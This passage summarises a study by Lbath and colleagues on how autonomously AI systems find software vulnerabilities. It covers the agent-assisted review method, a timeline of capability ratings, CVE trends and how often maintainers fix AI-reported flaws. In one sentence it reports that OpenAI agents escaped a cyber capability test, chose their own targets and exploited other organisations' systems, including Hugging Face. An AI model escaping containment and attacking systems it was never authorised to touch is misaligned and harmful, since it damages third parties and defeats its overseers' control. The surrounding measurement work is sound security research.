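Lbath and colleagues gathered 53,057 sources, far more than people could read. They included blog posts, news and maintainers' accounts, because companies often announce results there and never publish a paper. Language models did most of the sorting:

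1. Two agents independently marked 9,859 sources as relevant. Of these, 6,604 dated from 2024 or later and concerned real software.
2. A smaller model ranked the 6,604, and Claude agents read the top 1,100 in full. They had to support each value they recorded with a quotation.
3. A program searched for the quotations and found 99.6% of them word for word.
4. Agents scored each of the 16 combinations twice, once from these readings and once by searching afresh. The two runs agreed in 83% of comparisons about whether a system had reached a level.
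5. One agent argued for higher levels and another for lower ones. A third accepted 34 of their proposals and rejected 30.

The quotation check catches invented evidence, but an agent can still draw a conclusion that a genuine quotation doesn't support. Two of the authors therefore scored the 16 combinations themselves, and they agreed with the agents on the autonomy level of only ten. They then wrote down their scoring preferences, and the agents scored everything again. In a second check, the authors agreed on the highest level for 15 of the 16.

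The second result is the weaker test of the agents because the authors had adjusted the rules after seeing the disagreements. They were also reviewing the agents' answers, which is likely to produce more agreement than scoring from scratch. The result is better evidence that the final map reflects the authors' judgement. No source published a precision rate for 25 of the 128 entries, so the authors chose the correctness category for these from other signs, such as fixes that maintainers had accepted.

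Claude agents scored the evidence, and the only C3 ratings for fully autonomous work went to a Claude model. That doesn't show bias, especially as people reviewed every entry, but repeating the scoring with another company's model would be an easy way to check for it.

### Discovery since 2024

The table shows the main steps for discovery, counting systems at any level of access.

| Date | Rating | Main evidence | Grade |
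|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A2·C1 | Models performed single steps, such as writing harnesses, in pipelines designed by people | E1 |
| October 2024 | A3·C1 | An agent found zero-days that received CVE numbers | E2 |
| May 2025 | A3·C2 | Maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of RepoAudit's reported bugs | E2 |
| June 2025 | A4·C1 | 72% of XBOW's closed reports were genuine | E1 |
| August 2025 | A4·C2 | An agent for Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it reported | E2 |
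| May 2026 | A4·C3 | Reviewers upheld 90.6% of the assessed Mythos Preview findings | E3 |
| July 2026 | A5·C1 | OpenAI agents found and exploited unknown flaws in other organisations' systems | E3 |

The A5 result came from the agents that escaped from OpenAI's cyber capability test and chose their own targets. Hugging Face, which was one of the victims, and the research group METR confirmed what happened.

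The first result showing autonomous discovery at expert precision (A4·C2) came about eight months before Mythos Preview appeared. Systems that anyone can sign up for reached A4·C2 about nine months after the first system, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reached it after about 14 months. These delays are upper limits, because somebody may have used the models this way earlier without publishing the result. In October 2026, a system using the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro reported vulnerabilities in one production codebase, and 94.5% of its reports proved true.

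The ratings can't show whether newer systems find a larger share of the flaws. Two systems rated A4·C2 could differ tenfold in recall.

### Changes in public vulnerability records

Lbath and colleagues also looked for effects in public records, which don't depend on what an AI developer decides to announce. New CVE entries more than doubled in 2026. The share rated High or Critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, and it still rose when they compared only the same issuers and types of flaw. Severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. But a flaw's age is known mostly for Linux kernel entries, and for only 2% to 3% of others.

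More people are finding flaws as well. From January to October, entries credited 10,326 distinct finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never received one before. This fits the idea that AI has made discovery easier for newcomers but doesn't prove it, because most entries don't name the tool used. Entries that credit an AI system are about as likely to be severe as others from the same issuers.

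The review found no clear change in how fast vendors fix flaws or attackers exploit them. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' reports to vendors, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. The median for the latest quarter was longer, at 148 days, but covered only 28 fixed cases. For flaws that attackers are known to have exploited soon after publication, the median delay between the CVE entry and its listing in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws stayed at two to five days.

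How flaws are reported seems to matter a great deal to whether maintainers fix them. Maintainers had fixed 94% of the 87 flaws reported by Google's Big Sleep agent and 58% of the 62 reported by the FuzzingBrain team. Anthropic's reports were much more numerous, and maintainers had fixed 25% of those that an outside firm had reviewed and 5% of those sent directly. Review may make a report more convincing, but the reviewed findings were also more severe on average.
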